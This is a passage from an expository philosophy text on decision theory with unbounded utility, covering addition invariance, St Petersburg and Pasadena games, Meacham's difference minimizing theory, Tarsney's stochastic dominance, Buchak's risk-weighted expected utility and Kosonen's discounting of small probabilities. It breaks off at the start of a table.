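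One consequence is the sure-thing principle. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and there is a small chance that a meteorite will end life on Earth before either arrives. If the impact would send everyone to heaven for a number of days given by a St Petersburg game, neither meal has a finite expected utility. But the two meals are equally good if the meteorite strikes, so you should be able to ignore that possibility. We can derive this by dividing the difference between the meals into a part for the meteorite and a part for everything else. The first part is worth 0, and adding something worth 0 never changes a ranking, so only the second part matters.

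Another consequence is Colyvan's rule for differences that take finitely many values. Suppose X pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, while Y pays 6 on heads and 2 on tails. X − Y then pays 4 on heads and −2 on tails. A gain of 2 is worth 1 whether it comes on heads or on tails, so we can move the loss from tails to heads without changing the prospect's value. The result pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails, which by dominance is better than getting nothing, so X is better than Y.

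The symmetry principles follow easily. Adding the same amount to X and Y leaves X − Y unchanged, and so does negating both and swapping them. Doubling both turns X − Y into (X − Y) + (X − Y), which is at least as good as 0 if X − Y is. With totality, this argument extends to every positive rational factor. It does not seem to cover irrational factors, so the principle about stretching follows only in part.

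Without addition invariance, no two of these four principles imply the other two: the sure-thing principle, Colyvan's rule for simple differences, the principle about shifting, and the principle about rational stretching. Goodsell concludes that a theory without addition invariance would need at least three of them as separate axioms.

However, Goodsell also proves that the sure-thing principle and Colyvan's rule for simple differences already settle every comparison between two particular prospects that addition invariance settles. The advantage of addition invariance is that it explains these verdicts with a single axiom, and the same verdicts also follow from DTU combined with the symmetry principles.

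### Lauwers and Vallentyne on states and intervals

Vallentyne and Lauwers reach the conflict with stochastic equivalence with a different argument. They first extend Easwaran's weak expectations to prospects whose truncated expectations do not converge. For example, a game might have prizes of the same sizes as the Pasadena game's, but with signs chosen so that the running total of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities, stays between 0 and 1. Its first few prizes are 2, −2, −8/3, 4 and 32/5. They assign this game the interval from 0 to 1, so it is better than any negative utility and no better than 1. Similarly, a prospect with the interval from 4 to 5 is at least 1 and at most 3 units better than one with the interval from 2 to 3.

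These intervals depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs, and they cannot distinguish two prospects that are both infinitely valuable. To compare such prospects, Vallentyne and Lauwers look at which payoff each one gives in each state. They count X as n units more valuable than Y if X − Y has a weak expectation of n. This means only that X is as good as Y would be with n units added in every state, and it doesn't require subtracting infinity from infinity.

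By this rule, a prospect that pays the average of X₁ and X₂ in each state is one unit better than W. But the rule does not rank X₁ against W, because X₁ − W has no weak expectation. Stochastic equivalence would make X₁ and W equally good, and likewise X₂ and W. The average of two equally good prospects would then be better than either of them.

Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* reports that Lauwers and Vallentyne reject both stochastic equivalence and stochastic dominance because of the three-ticket theorem and a related case they credit to James Joyce. In Meacham's version, adapted here to prizes of 2ⁿ, a player chooses between an ordinary St Petersburg ticket and one called Double or Nothing. The second ticket works like the first, except that another fair coin then doubles the prize on heads and cancels it on tails.

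| Ticket | Chance 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double or Nothing | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Stochastic dominance requires the player to refuse Double or Nothing. This seems odd, since a fair chance to double a prize or lose it is neither good nor bad for any particular prize. A third ticket, Nothing or Double, doubles the prize on tails and cancels it on heads. It is also worse than the ordinary ticket by stochastic dominance. Yet the average of these two tickets equals the ordinary ticket in every state, so the average is better than either of them.

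Addition invariance rules out this result. The two altered tickets always add up to two ordinary ones, so they can't both be worse than an ordinary one. All three can still be equally good. X₁ is Double or Nothing with a consolation prize of 2 on tails, and a half chance of 2 is worth 1. So if Double or Nothing is as good as W, X₁ is one unit better than W, as it was when we treated X₁ and X₂ alike.

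Meacham accepts the odd results and thinks the principles against them hold only in finite cases. If they also held in infinite cases, we could start with a sure utility of 1 and repeatedly replace the prize with a fair chance of double or nothing, without changing the value. After k rounds, this leaves a 1/2ᵏ chance of 2ᵏ, and after infinitely many it leaves nothing. Everyone therefore has to limit the principle that such bets are neutral. But this example doubles the same prize repeatedly, while Joyce's case doubles each prize only once, so someone could reject neutrality in the first case and accept it in the second.

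### Whether prospects can be added

Addition invariance requires prospects to have sums and differences. Savage's framework guarantees this, because every assignment of outcomes to states is a prospect. Goodsell doubts that real options have them. You may be able to go swimming or go shopping, but have no option that is sure to yield the utility of swimming plus the utility of shopping.

Counting every proposition as a prospect, even those that nobody can make true, doesn't help. A proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't", results in the actual outcome, which has some utility x. The sum of this proposition and itself would have to be a proposition that would yield 2x. If the sum were true, the actual utility would be both x and 2x, so the sum could be true only when x is 0. Goodsell shows that, under plausible assumptions about what would happen if a proposition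 were true, such a sum exists only if every outcome has utility 0.

Someone could restrict addition invariance to prospects that have sums, but it would then no longer imply the full sure-thing principle. Still, this is a weak reason to prefer DTU, because DTU's own axioms include Savage's assumption about prospects. Goodsell also thinks the assumption is mostly harmless, since it is probably true of some limited range of prospects. The objection matters mainly because DTU can do without states, while addition invariance always needs a way to match what one prospect would yield with what another would have yielded.

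### Coins that nobody tossed

This matching can be hard to establish. Suppose you can take a St Petersburg ticket, or a ticket on the same series of tosses with a spare coin used for the first toss. You take the ordinary ticket, and nobody tosses the spare coin. By stochastic equivalence, the two tickets are equally good. Addition invariance makes their ranking depend on how the spare coin would have landed:

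- If it would have landed the same way as the original coin did, the tickets would always pay the same amount, so they are equally good.
- If its result would have been independent of the original coin's, the difference between the tickets has no expected utility, and addition invariance does not settle how they compare.

Goodsell thinks it is unclear which of these is right, so addition invariance makes it even harder to tell which of our options is best. But stochastic equivalence is not easy to apply either, because it requires the probabilities to match exactly. If one coin has a 0.51 chance of landing heads on each toss, the nth prize contributes 0.98 × 1.02ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected utility, while with a fair coin it contributes 1. This slight bias makes that coin's ticket better by more than any finite amount. We rarely know that two real coins have exactly the same chance of landing heads.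 The problem of untossed coins also doesn't arise for W, X₁ and X₂ if someone will toss both coins whichever ticket the player holds.

Addition invariance has a practical advantage for total utilitarians. Let Z be the welfare of people whom our choices can't affect. If X + Z ≿ Y + Z exactly when X ≿ Y, we can choose between X and Y without knowing anything about Z. Stochastic equivalence does not always allow this. It implies that X₁ and W are equally good, but if Z = −W, the totals are X₁ − W and 0, and DTU with the symmetry principles implies that the first is one unit better. This example requires Z to depend on the same coins as the tickets, however. If Z is independent of the coins, X₁ + Z and W + Z have the same probabilities, so stochastic equivalence implies that they are equally good too.

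### Choices and news

Goodsell's last objection relies on distinguishing two ways to evaluate an act. Its *decision-value* is how good it is as a choice, and its *news-value* is how good it would be to learn that someone will do it. Suppose a blessing at birth causes people both to live piously and to go to heaven. Living piously is a burden and does not help them get there. Learning that you will live piously is then good news, although living piously is a poor choice. Causal decision theorists distinguish the two values, while evidential decision theorists such as Jeffrey treat them as the same.

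Piety's value as a choice differs from its value as news because piety is a sign of something it doesn't cause. A bet on a fair coin is normally not a sign of how the coin will land, so its two values should agree. Suppose that W and X₁ are not equally good as choices, and that a player is equally likely to choose either, however the coins will land. You hear which ticket the player has chosen. No level of utility is more likely under one choice than under the other, so it is hard to see how one could be better news. But if the two values agree for such bets, one choice must be better news.

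A defender of addition invariance can reply that it applies only to choices. We evaluate news by how likely each outcome is given what we learn, without subtracting one prospect from another state by state. But then W and X₁ are equally good as news and not as choices, even though neither choice is a sign of anything it doesn't cause. This is harder to accept than the uncertainty about untossed coins, because it remains even if everyone knows that the coins are exactly fair and how each ticket would pay.

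Meacham argues for stochastic equivalence in a similar way. If you care only about money, it seems your choice should depend only on how much each option might bring you and how likely each amount is, not on the mechanism that produces the money. Meacham calls stochastic equivalence a "Moorean fact", meaning roughly that it is more obvious than the premises of any argument against it.

### Meacham's difference minimizing theory

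Meacham's *difference minimizing theory* keeps stochastic equivalence and still compares prospects by their differences. It pairs the results of two prospects by rank, rather than by state as Colyvan's rule does, matching worst with worst and so on upwards. We can picture each prospect as a strip of length 1, on which every possible utility takes up a length equal to its probability, in order from lowest to highest. The theory compares two prospects by the average difference in utility between their strips. This works even if there is no lowest or highest utility.

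Suppose the Pasadena and Altadena games use separate coins, so that Colyvan's rule does not rank them. Altadena's strip is one unit higher than Pasadena's along its whole length, so Altadena is one unit better.

The theory also applies when a choice affects the probabilities. A big bet wins 2 if a coin lands tails and loses 2 if it lands heads, while a small bet wins or loses 1. If you take the big bet, a friend will toss a biased coin with a 2/3 chance of tails. If you take the small bet, the friend will toss a fair coin. Along the lowest third of the strips, the big bet is 1 unit behind. It is 3 units ahead along the next sixth and 1 unit ahead along the top half. The average difference is

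1/3 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3,

so you should take the big bet.

When the average difference is undefined, Meacham uses a version of Easwaran's principal values. Even if the truncated differences never converge, the theory can favour one prospect, provided that the differences stay above zero from some point on and meet a condition on extreme results. Prospects with the same probabilities have identical strips, so the theory satisfies stochastic equivalence. It also satisfies stochastic dominance.

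To escape the contradiction about the three tickets, Meacham questions how Seidenfeld and colleagues treat indifference. They count two prospects as indifferent whenever neither is preferred to the other, and they assume that this relation is transitive. Let D be Double or Nothing, using the same second coin as X₁. According to Meacham's theory, neither X₁ − W nor D − W is better or worse than 0. But X₁ − W is better than D − W, because it pays 2 more whenever the second coin lands tails. So being neither better nor worse is not transitive, and step 3 of the proof fails.

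If indifference instead means being exactly as good, it is transitive, but then Meacham rejects step 2. X₁ is exactly as good as W, but it doesn't follow that X₁ − W is exactly as good as 0. DTU with the symmetry principles must also reject step 2, since it makes X₁ − W worth 1.

Meacham's distinction allows two compromises, which Goodsell shows to be consistent:

- Keep addition invariance, and say only that prospects with the same probabilities are neither better nor worse than each other.
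- Keep stochastic equivalence, and say only that X is not worse than Y exactly when X − Y is not worse than 0.

Meacham prefers the second compromise. It still implies Colyvan's rule for simple differences, but it no longer implies the sure-thing principle without further assumptions, so it loses part of what made addition invariance attractive. Both compromises also require that some prospects be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as each other. Totality rules out such prospects, so under it each weakened principle is equivalent to the original and the contradiction returns.

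## Leaving some prospects unranked

Many philosophers doubt totality for reasons unrelated to infinity. Giving it up, as Meacham's compromises require, is therefore a fairly mild way to accommodate unbounded utility.

Leaving some prospects unranked does not by itself remove the contradiction. The derivation needs totality only for simple prospects with comparable outcomes, so someone who leaves only infinite prospects unranked still has to drop the countable sure-thing principle. But they don't have to compare prospects when no verdict seems justified. For example, DTU implies that the alternating St Petersburg prospect is better than, worse than or as good as −1/2, but doesn't determine which. The weaker theory DU allows it to be none of these.

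### Starting from dominance

Classical decision theory relies on representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function. Savage's theorem assumes totality. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), Easwaran takes probabilities and utilities as given and builds a ranking from them. He begins with statewise dominance, then adds conditions under which people should be indifferent between prospects.

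One condition is that swapping outcomes among equally likely states makes no difference to how a prospect ranks. Like Meacham's theory, this theory ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game even when separate coins determine them. It gives the same rankings as expected utility theory and also ranks some prospects whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined. It leaves two prospects unranked when its conditions don't determine how they compare.

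### A total ranking that nobody can write down

Lauwers showed in 2016 that a total ranking of this kind cannot be explicitly constructed. So any theory that someone can fully write down must leave some prospects unranked against each other.

In one example, the prizes and their probabilities are those of the St Petersburg game, but a separate fair coin toss decides whether each prize will be a gain or a loss. The resulting prospect is X, and −X is the same prospect with gains and losses exchanged. Suppose a total ranking satisfies independence and ranks simple prospects by expected utility. Each prize contributes 1 or −1 to X and the opposite to −X, so each toss raises or lowers the gap between X and −X by 2 units.

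If the ranking followed an ordinary explicit rule, we could ask how likely the gap is to be finite:

1. The first N coins spread the gap over a range that grows with N. The chance that it lies between any two fixed numbers is therefore smaller than any positive number, so the gap is almost certainly infinite.
2. No finite number of coins affects whether an infinite gap favours X or −X. By a standard theorem, Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the probability that it favours X is therefore 0 or 1.
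3. Reversing every coin exchanges X and −X, so each is equally likely to be ahead. The probability should therefore be 1/2.

This is a contradiction, so for some amount, the set of coin sequences that put X ahead by at least that amount has no defined probability. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that such sets exist, but the proof does not identify one. The partial ranking by truncated expectations is easy to write down, but it almost certainly leaves X and −X unranked, because the running total of gains and losses keeps swinging between positive and negative values.

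If a ranking is supposed to describe someone's preferences or guide their choices, one that nobody can specify seems useless. Choosing one ultrafilter over another would also be arbitrary, since no evidence could show which is right. But someone who thinks of the ranking as a set of facts about value can accept that some of those facts are unknowable. Goodsell's consistency proof requires only that a suitable ranking exist, and a person can still compare particular prospects without knowing the rest of the ranking.

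### Whether the gaps can be filled

Suppose you have no preference between two jobs and neither seems exactly as good as the other. It would be strange if you could not make up your mind without becoming irrational. Goodsell turns this thought into a principle called *Coherent Extensibility*, which has two parts:

- If a coherent set of preferences does not rank Y strictly above X, it can be extended to a coherent set that ranks X at least as high as Y.
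- If each of a series of coherent sets of preferences extends the ones before it, some coherent set extends them all.

The first part lets a person fill one gap, and the second lets them continue through infinitely many. By Zorn's lemma, the two parts together imply that some coherent set of preferences is total. So whether DTU is consistent matters even to people who reject totality, if they accept DTU's other principles as requirements of coherence.

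Meacham's compromises fail the same test, because filling every gap in the ranking would bring back the contradiction about the three tickets. A defender could reply that "neither better nor worse" is sometimes the correct verdict rather than a sign of indecision, and that we should not expect to replace it. This reply is more plausible if the ranking concerns which prospects are really better, since Coherent Extensibility is about what someone could coherently prefer.

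Lauwers's result means that people cannot write down an extension that fills every gap in advance, though they may be able to fill any particular gap when they face a choice.

### Stochastic dominance as the whole of rational choice

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a theory that requires much less, on which an option is rationally permissible exactly when no available option stochastically dominates it. Most decision theorists agree that people should reject dominated options, but Tarsney suggests that rationality may require nothing more of choices under risk.

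This seems far too permissive. If all that matters is saving lives, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people does not stochastically dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option is more likely to save at least one person. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain about everything their choice does not affect. This *background uncertainty* can make one option dominate another that it would not otherwise dominate.

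Suppose you can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither option dominates the other if these are the only lives that matter. Now add an unknown background total, measured in the value of lives, and consider the chance that the final total reaches some level x:

- The gamble can raise the total to x or above if the background is less than 2 units below x.
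- It can lower the total below x if the background is x or less than 1 unit above it.

Each change requires the coin to land the right way, which has a chance of 1/2. But the first range of background totals is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble increases the chance of reaching x unless background totals are at least twice as likely, per unit, in the second range as in the first. If the gamble increases this chance for every x, it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

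Tarsney proves a general version for options with finitely many possible payoffs. The option with the higher expected payoff dominates if the uncertainty about the background total is spread widely enough and the chances of extreme totals shrink no faster than exponentially.

This recovers expected-value reasoning much more fully for ordinary gambles than for long shots. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its average. The agent can either do nothing or take an action that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving lives.

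| Possible benefit | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Saving 2 lives | More than 25% | More than about 25.2% |
| Saving 2,000 lives | More than 0.025% | More than about 0.3% |

For the second gamble, the chance has to be about twelve times what expected value requires. If the alternative is saving one life for certain, no finite prize makes a long shot dominant once its probability falls below some threshold. Tarsney estimates this threshold at roughly one divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If the middle half is a billion lives wide, the threshold is about one in a billion.

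Uncertainty about the size of the universe could easily provide a background this wide. Tarsney notes that there is no known upper limit on the number of galaxies if the universe is finite, and uses a distribution from cosmology in which the probability of a volume V is proportional to V to the power −5/3. The expected volume is then infinite. If average welfare could be positive or negative, the expected total value may be undefined whatever anyone does. In that case, ordinary expected utility theory cannot compare even saving one life with saving two, but stochastic dominance still favours saving two.

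Tarsney uses a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, to explain how distant galaxies could affect whether someone should take a risk on Earth, which may seem odd. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems permissible. But suppose a box will later add or subtract a random number of happy years, typically thousands, with a negative total meaning unhappy years. The safe choice no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100, so it now seems clear that he should gamble.

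The explanation depends on treating the payoff and the background as parts of one total, which is natural for utilitarians. Tarsney argues that, for people who care only about their own lives, even a slight suspicion that the background has heavy tails is enough, because the heaviest-tailed hypothesis eventually determines the chances of extreme totals. But the background's spread may be too small to make much difference.

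### Choosing a St Petersburg or Pasadena ticket

Without background uncertainty, Tarsney's theory permits people to refuse a St Petersburg ticket but not to choose an unsweetened ticket over a sweetened one. The table compares the theory's verdicts with those of expected utility theory when the value of a St Petersburg ticket is counted as infinite.

| Available options | Expected utility theory permits | Tarsney's theory permits |
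|---|---|---|
| Utility 100 or St Petersburg | St Petersburg | Either |
| Utility 100, St Petersburg or sweetened St Petersburg | Either ticket | Utility 100 or the sweetened ticket |
| Utility 100 or Pasadena | Either, since they are incomparable | Either |
| Utility 100, Pasadena or Altadena | Any of them, since they are incomparable | Utility 100 or Altadena |

Given background uncertainty, people must choose the St Petersburg ticket over some sure payoffs, because the ticket dominates them. With the background distribution in the example about saving lives, it dominates sure payoffs up to about 7.7 units. With a distribution of the same shape whose middle half is a billion units wide, the limit is still only about 30. People may choose a sure payoff above the limit over the ticket.

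The theory also avoids the contradiction about First-Toss and Second-Toss. Suppose that, after the first toss, the coin takes n more tosses to land tails. If n is 2 or more, neither prospect dominates the other, because First-Toss may pay either less or more than Second-Toss. Wide background uncertainty can make First-Toss dominant for small n, but not for every n. A ranking by stochastic dominance alone satisfies the countable sure-thing principle, because if one prospect is at least as likely as another to reach any given level of utility under each event, it is also at least as likely to do so overall.

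But this is a much larger concession than leaving only infinite prospects unranked. It requires giving up totality for simple prospects, and with it the guarantee that they rank by expected utility. We can then no longer define utility by finding gambles that are exactly as good as sure outcomes, so Tarsney needs another source for the utility scale, such as the number of lives saved.

Permissiveness also creates a problem when people make several choices. Tarsney's theory, applied to each trade separately, permits someone with a sweetened St Petersburg ticket to exchange it for a sure 100, and then to exchange the 100 for a plain ticket. Together, the trades leave that person one unit worse off however the coin lands. A person who compares whole plans can avoid this loss, since keeping the sweetened ticket dominates making both trades.

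### When the outcomes are incomparable too

So far, every outcome has had a utility, and only prospects have been incomparable. If outcomes can also be incomparable, stochastic dominance itself becomes controversial. Caspar Hare introduced a well-known example in 2010, and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) gives a version with careers. In it, you have no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, and adding a dollar to either one would not give you a preference.

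| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Stochastic dominance requires you to prefer the sweetened gamble, because it gives the same chances of better versions of the same careers. Yet however the coin lands, you will not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain gamble's. Some philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, conclude that you do not have to prefer the sweetened gamble before the coin lands.

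One argument for this conclusion is that you may defer to your better-informed future self. Francis and Gustafsson answer that such deference is not generally safe. If one ticket wins a dollar on heads and another wins a dollar on tails, you know you will prefer one after the toss, but you should be indifferent beforehand. They also argue that you care about careers because of features such as pay and fulfilment. The gambles are equal in fulfilment, and the sweetened one is better in pay.

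The positive argument for stochastic dominance uses transitivity, the sure-thing principle and the claim that only probabilities matter when the outcomes are comparable. We can illustrate the argument by adding a third state whose outcome is an early death, which is worse than either career. All three states are equally likely.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Lawyer | Poet | Death |
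| Swap lawyer and death | Death | Poet | Lawyer |
| Swap poet and death | Poet | Death | Lawyer |
| Swap lawyer and death again | Poet | Lawyer | Death |

Each swap involves only comparable outcomes, so each gamble is as good as the one before by the sure-thing principle. By transitivity, the first and last are equally good. They agree in state 3, so we can ignore that state and conclude that exchanging the two careers between heads and tails makes no difference. Adding a dollar to both careers is then an improvement in every state. Someone who rejects the verdict about sweetening must therefore reject at least one fairly modest premise.

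A different problem concerns the definition of stochastic dominance. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell describes a writer who wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere, neither of which is better than the other. One café, the Percolator, is sometimes closed, and finding it closed would waste most of the writer's day.

| Café | Both | Coffee only | Atmosphere only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
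| Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The usual definition of stochastic dominance compares prospects' chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome. The Percolator has a higher chance than Quixote's of providing both coffee and atmosphere. Each has a 2/3 chance of doing at least as well as coffee alone, and the same chance of doing at least as well as atmosphere alone. So the Percolator stochastically dominates Quixote's under this definition. But if getting neither is bad enough, Quixote's is clearly better.

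Russell solves this by comparing the chances of meeting each standard, including standards that do not correspond to a single outcome. The Percolator no longer dominates, because it has only a 2/3 chance of providing coffee or atmosphere, while Quixote's is certain to. The repaired definition still favours the sweetened careers. It also agrees with the usual definition when every outcome has a real-valued utility, so the problem does not affect DTU or Tarsney's verdicts about St Petersburg and Pasadena tickets. But Tarsney also counts the ability to handle incomparable outcomes as an advantage of stochastic dominance, and that advantage depends on Russell's definition.

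## Giving up the sure-thing principle: risk weighting and ignored probabilities

Tarsney's theory lets people refuse a long shot by leaving it unranked. Two other theories rank long shots but give them less weight than their probabilities suggest. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak allows people to care more about a gamble's worse outcomes than its better ones. Other philosophers think people may ignore very small probabilities. Both theories violate Savage's finite sure-thing principle, and so the countable one too, but unlike DTU, they seem to give the St Petersburg prospect a finite value.

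### The Allais choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates Buchak's theory with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but won't risk a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is much larger. Expected utility theory has to describe both people the same way, by assigning the second cup less utility than the first.

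The economist Maurice Allais described a more serious problem in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets at random. The player chooses between gambles 1 and 2, and then separately between gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

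Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same amount on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts of money can make both preferences maximise expected utility.

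Some defenders of expected utility reply that the table omits regret. A player who gets nothing from gamble 3 also regrets having given up a certain million, so this outcome is worse than getting nothing from gamble 1. On this view, the outcomes that seemed to be the same are different, and the preferences break no rule. But if theorists can redescribe outcomes whenever people's preferences break a rule, the rule may no longer exclude anything.

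### Buchak's formula

Buchak instead changes how utilities combine. List a gamble's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The gamble's *risk-weighted expected utility* is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts with the utility the player is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to how likely the player is to get at least that much. The *risk function* r turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only 1/4. If each cup of coffee has utility 1, the coin toss between two cups and none is then worth 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, less than one cup for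 certain.

The same function allows the Allais preferences. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and gamble 2 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121. Gamble 4 is worth 1, while gamble 3 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. The 1% chance of getting nothing matters more in the second choice because it makes a certain gain only nearly certain. Squaring lowers the weight of the first million from 1 to 0.9801, a drop of almost 2%.

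Another motive comes from a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose someone always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they are. If they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize of any size. That seems unreasonable, even though refusing the small bet seems reasonable. Risk weighting can explain the caution about small bets without implying that additional money is almost worthless.

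These arguments concern ordinary sums of money, so they are equally strong whether or not utility is bounded. The usual dynamic objections to breaking the sure-thing principle, such as the objection that people who break it will refuse free information, don't depend on unbounded utility either.

### The St Petersburg game with larger prizes

With r(p) = p², the St Petersburg prospect has a finite value because each increase from one prize to the next is twice the previous increase but has a quarter of the previous weight. The table compares this game with one that uses the same coin but pays 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ.

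| Tosses needed | Chance of needing at least this many | Weight | Amount added when the prize is 2ⁿ | Amount added when the prize is 4ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 | 1/4 × 12 = 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 × 4 = 1/4 | 1/16 × 48 = 3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/64 × 8 = 1/8 | 1/64 × 192 = 3 |

The original game is worth 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3. In the other game, every step after the first adds 3, so the total grows without bound.

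The game with larger prizes could be called the real St Petersburg game. By the gamble method of measuring utility, an outcome has utility 2 if a 1/2 chance of it, with utility 0 otherwise, is as good as a sure utility of 1. For someone with r(p) = p², that outcome has utility 4 in Buchak's formula, because r(1/2) × 4 = 1/4 × 4 = 1. In general, an outcome with utility x by the gamble method has utility x² in the formula. A game that pays 2ⁿ by the gamble method therefore pays 4ⁿ in the formula, and this person gives it no finite value.

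The same problem arises for any risk function that gives some weight to every positive probability. If utility has no upper limit, we can choose prizes that grow fast enough to cancel the shrinking weights. Caution about gains also makes the problem worse for losses. In the symmetrical St Petersburg prospect, whose gains and losses match exactly, r(p) = p² makes the gains add up to a finite amount but roughly doubles the weight of the rare, enormous losses, so the prospect is worse than every outcome.

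Someone who accepts risk weighting for other reasons could still use Goodsell's method, truncating all prospects at the same level, comparing their risk-weighted values, and then raising the level. This would rank the sweetened game above the plain one, but it would not give either game a finite value. Giving all such games finite values requires either bounded utility or a risk function that gives no weight to sufficiently small chances of gain or loss.

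### Ignoring the tenth toss

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own response to his game was that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. More recently, Nicholas Smith defended ignoring small probabilities in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), as did Bradley Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton thinks people ought to ignore them, while Smith thinks they may but don't have to.

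Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines several versions of the proposal. The simplest is *Naive Discounting*, on which people should remove every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and then maximise expected utility.

With a threshold of 1/1,000, the player in a St Petersburg game counts the first nine prizes, since the ninth has a probability of 1/512. The tenth has a probability of 1/1,024, so the player ignores it and all later prizes. The first nine prizes contribute 9 to the expectation and have a total probability of 511/512, so the game is worth 9 ÷ (511/512), or about 9.02.

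Smith defends this method partly because it gives the Pasadena game a single value. With the same threshold, the first nine terms of the game's series add up to about 0.746, and scaling up the probabilities raises this to about 0.747. A finite sum is the same in any order, so rearranging the terms no longer changes the result, as it did with the full series. The Altadena game is worth one unit more, as it should be.

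However, these values depend on the threshold. If it were 1/500, the ninth prize would also be ignored, and Pasadena would be worth about 0.637. Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds, which imply very different prices for a St Petersburg ticket.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Value of the St Petersburg prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | About 13 |
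| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | About 17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A run of at least 50 tails seems negligible | About 50 |

Buffon reasoned that sensible people ignore the chance of dying on a given day. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold for ignoring small probabilities, within reason. A personal threshold is less troubling if the theory describes one person's rational preferences than if it is meant to establish which prospects are really better. Smith allows the threshold to vary with the situation.

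### How to count outcomes

The player above ignores the prizes from the tenth toss on because each has a probability below 1/1000. But the chance of winning one of them is 1/512, which is above the threshold. If we count "a prize of at least 1,024" as a single outcome, the player can't ignore it, and the expectation is infinite again. If we instead distinguish outcomes by details such as exactly where each coin lands, every outcome is so unlikely that the player has to ignore them all.

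Kosonen's solution is to treat outcomes as different only when the player prefers one to the other. Getting a dollar and getting an apple count as the same outcome for someone who is indifferent between them. This rule makes each prize in the St Petersburg game a separate outcome, so the value is still 9.02.

The rule does not help when every outcome's probability falls below the threshold. This could happen in a raffle with 2,000 tickets that all win different prizes, each with a probability of 1/2,000. The player could lower the threshold until the prizes count, but this fails if a dart can land on any point of a board and each point yields a different utility, because each exact utility then has probability 0. Kosonen notes that a defender could dismiss such cases as rare in practice.

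### When a better prize makes a gamble worse

Even when it is clear which outcomes count as the same, ignoring some of them violates dominance. Suppose the tenth prize in a St Petersburg game rises from 1,024 to a million. The new game never pays less and sometimes pays more, but under Naive Discounting the two games are equally good, because the player ignores the tenth prize in both.

*Lexical Discounting* addresses this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. If two prospects have the same value after discounting, people choose the one with the higher ordinary expected utility. But an improvement can also make a prospect look strictly worse, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply in that case.

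This happens if the organisers cap the St Petersburg prizes at 1,024. The player then has a 1/512 chance of winning exactly 1,024, which is high enough to count, so that prize contributes 2 to the expectation and the capped game is worth 11. Removing the cap raises every prize from the eleventh toss on and lowers none. Yet it reduces the game's value to about 9.02, because the prizes of 1,024 or more are now all different and each is too unlikely to count.

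Kosonen shows that the same thing happens with finitely many outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 0.03 and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100.

| Prospect | 1 to 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 to 100 | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
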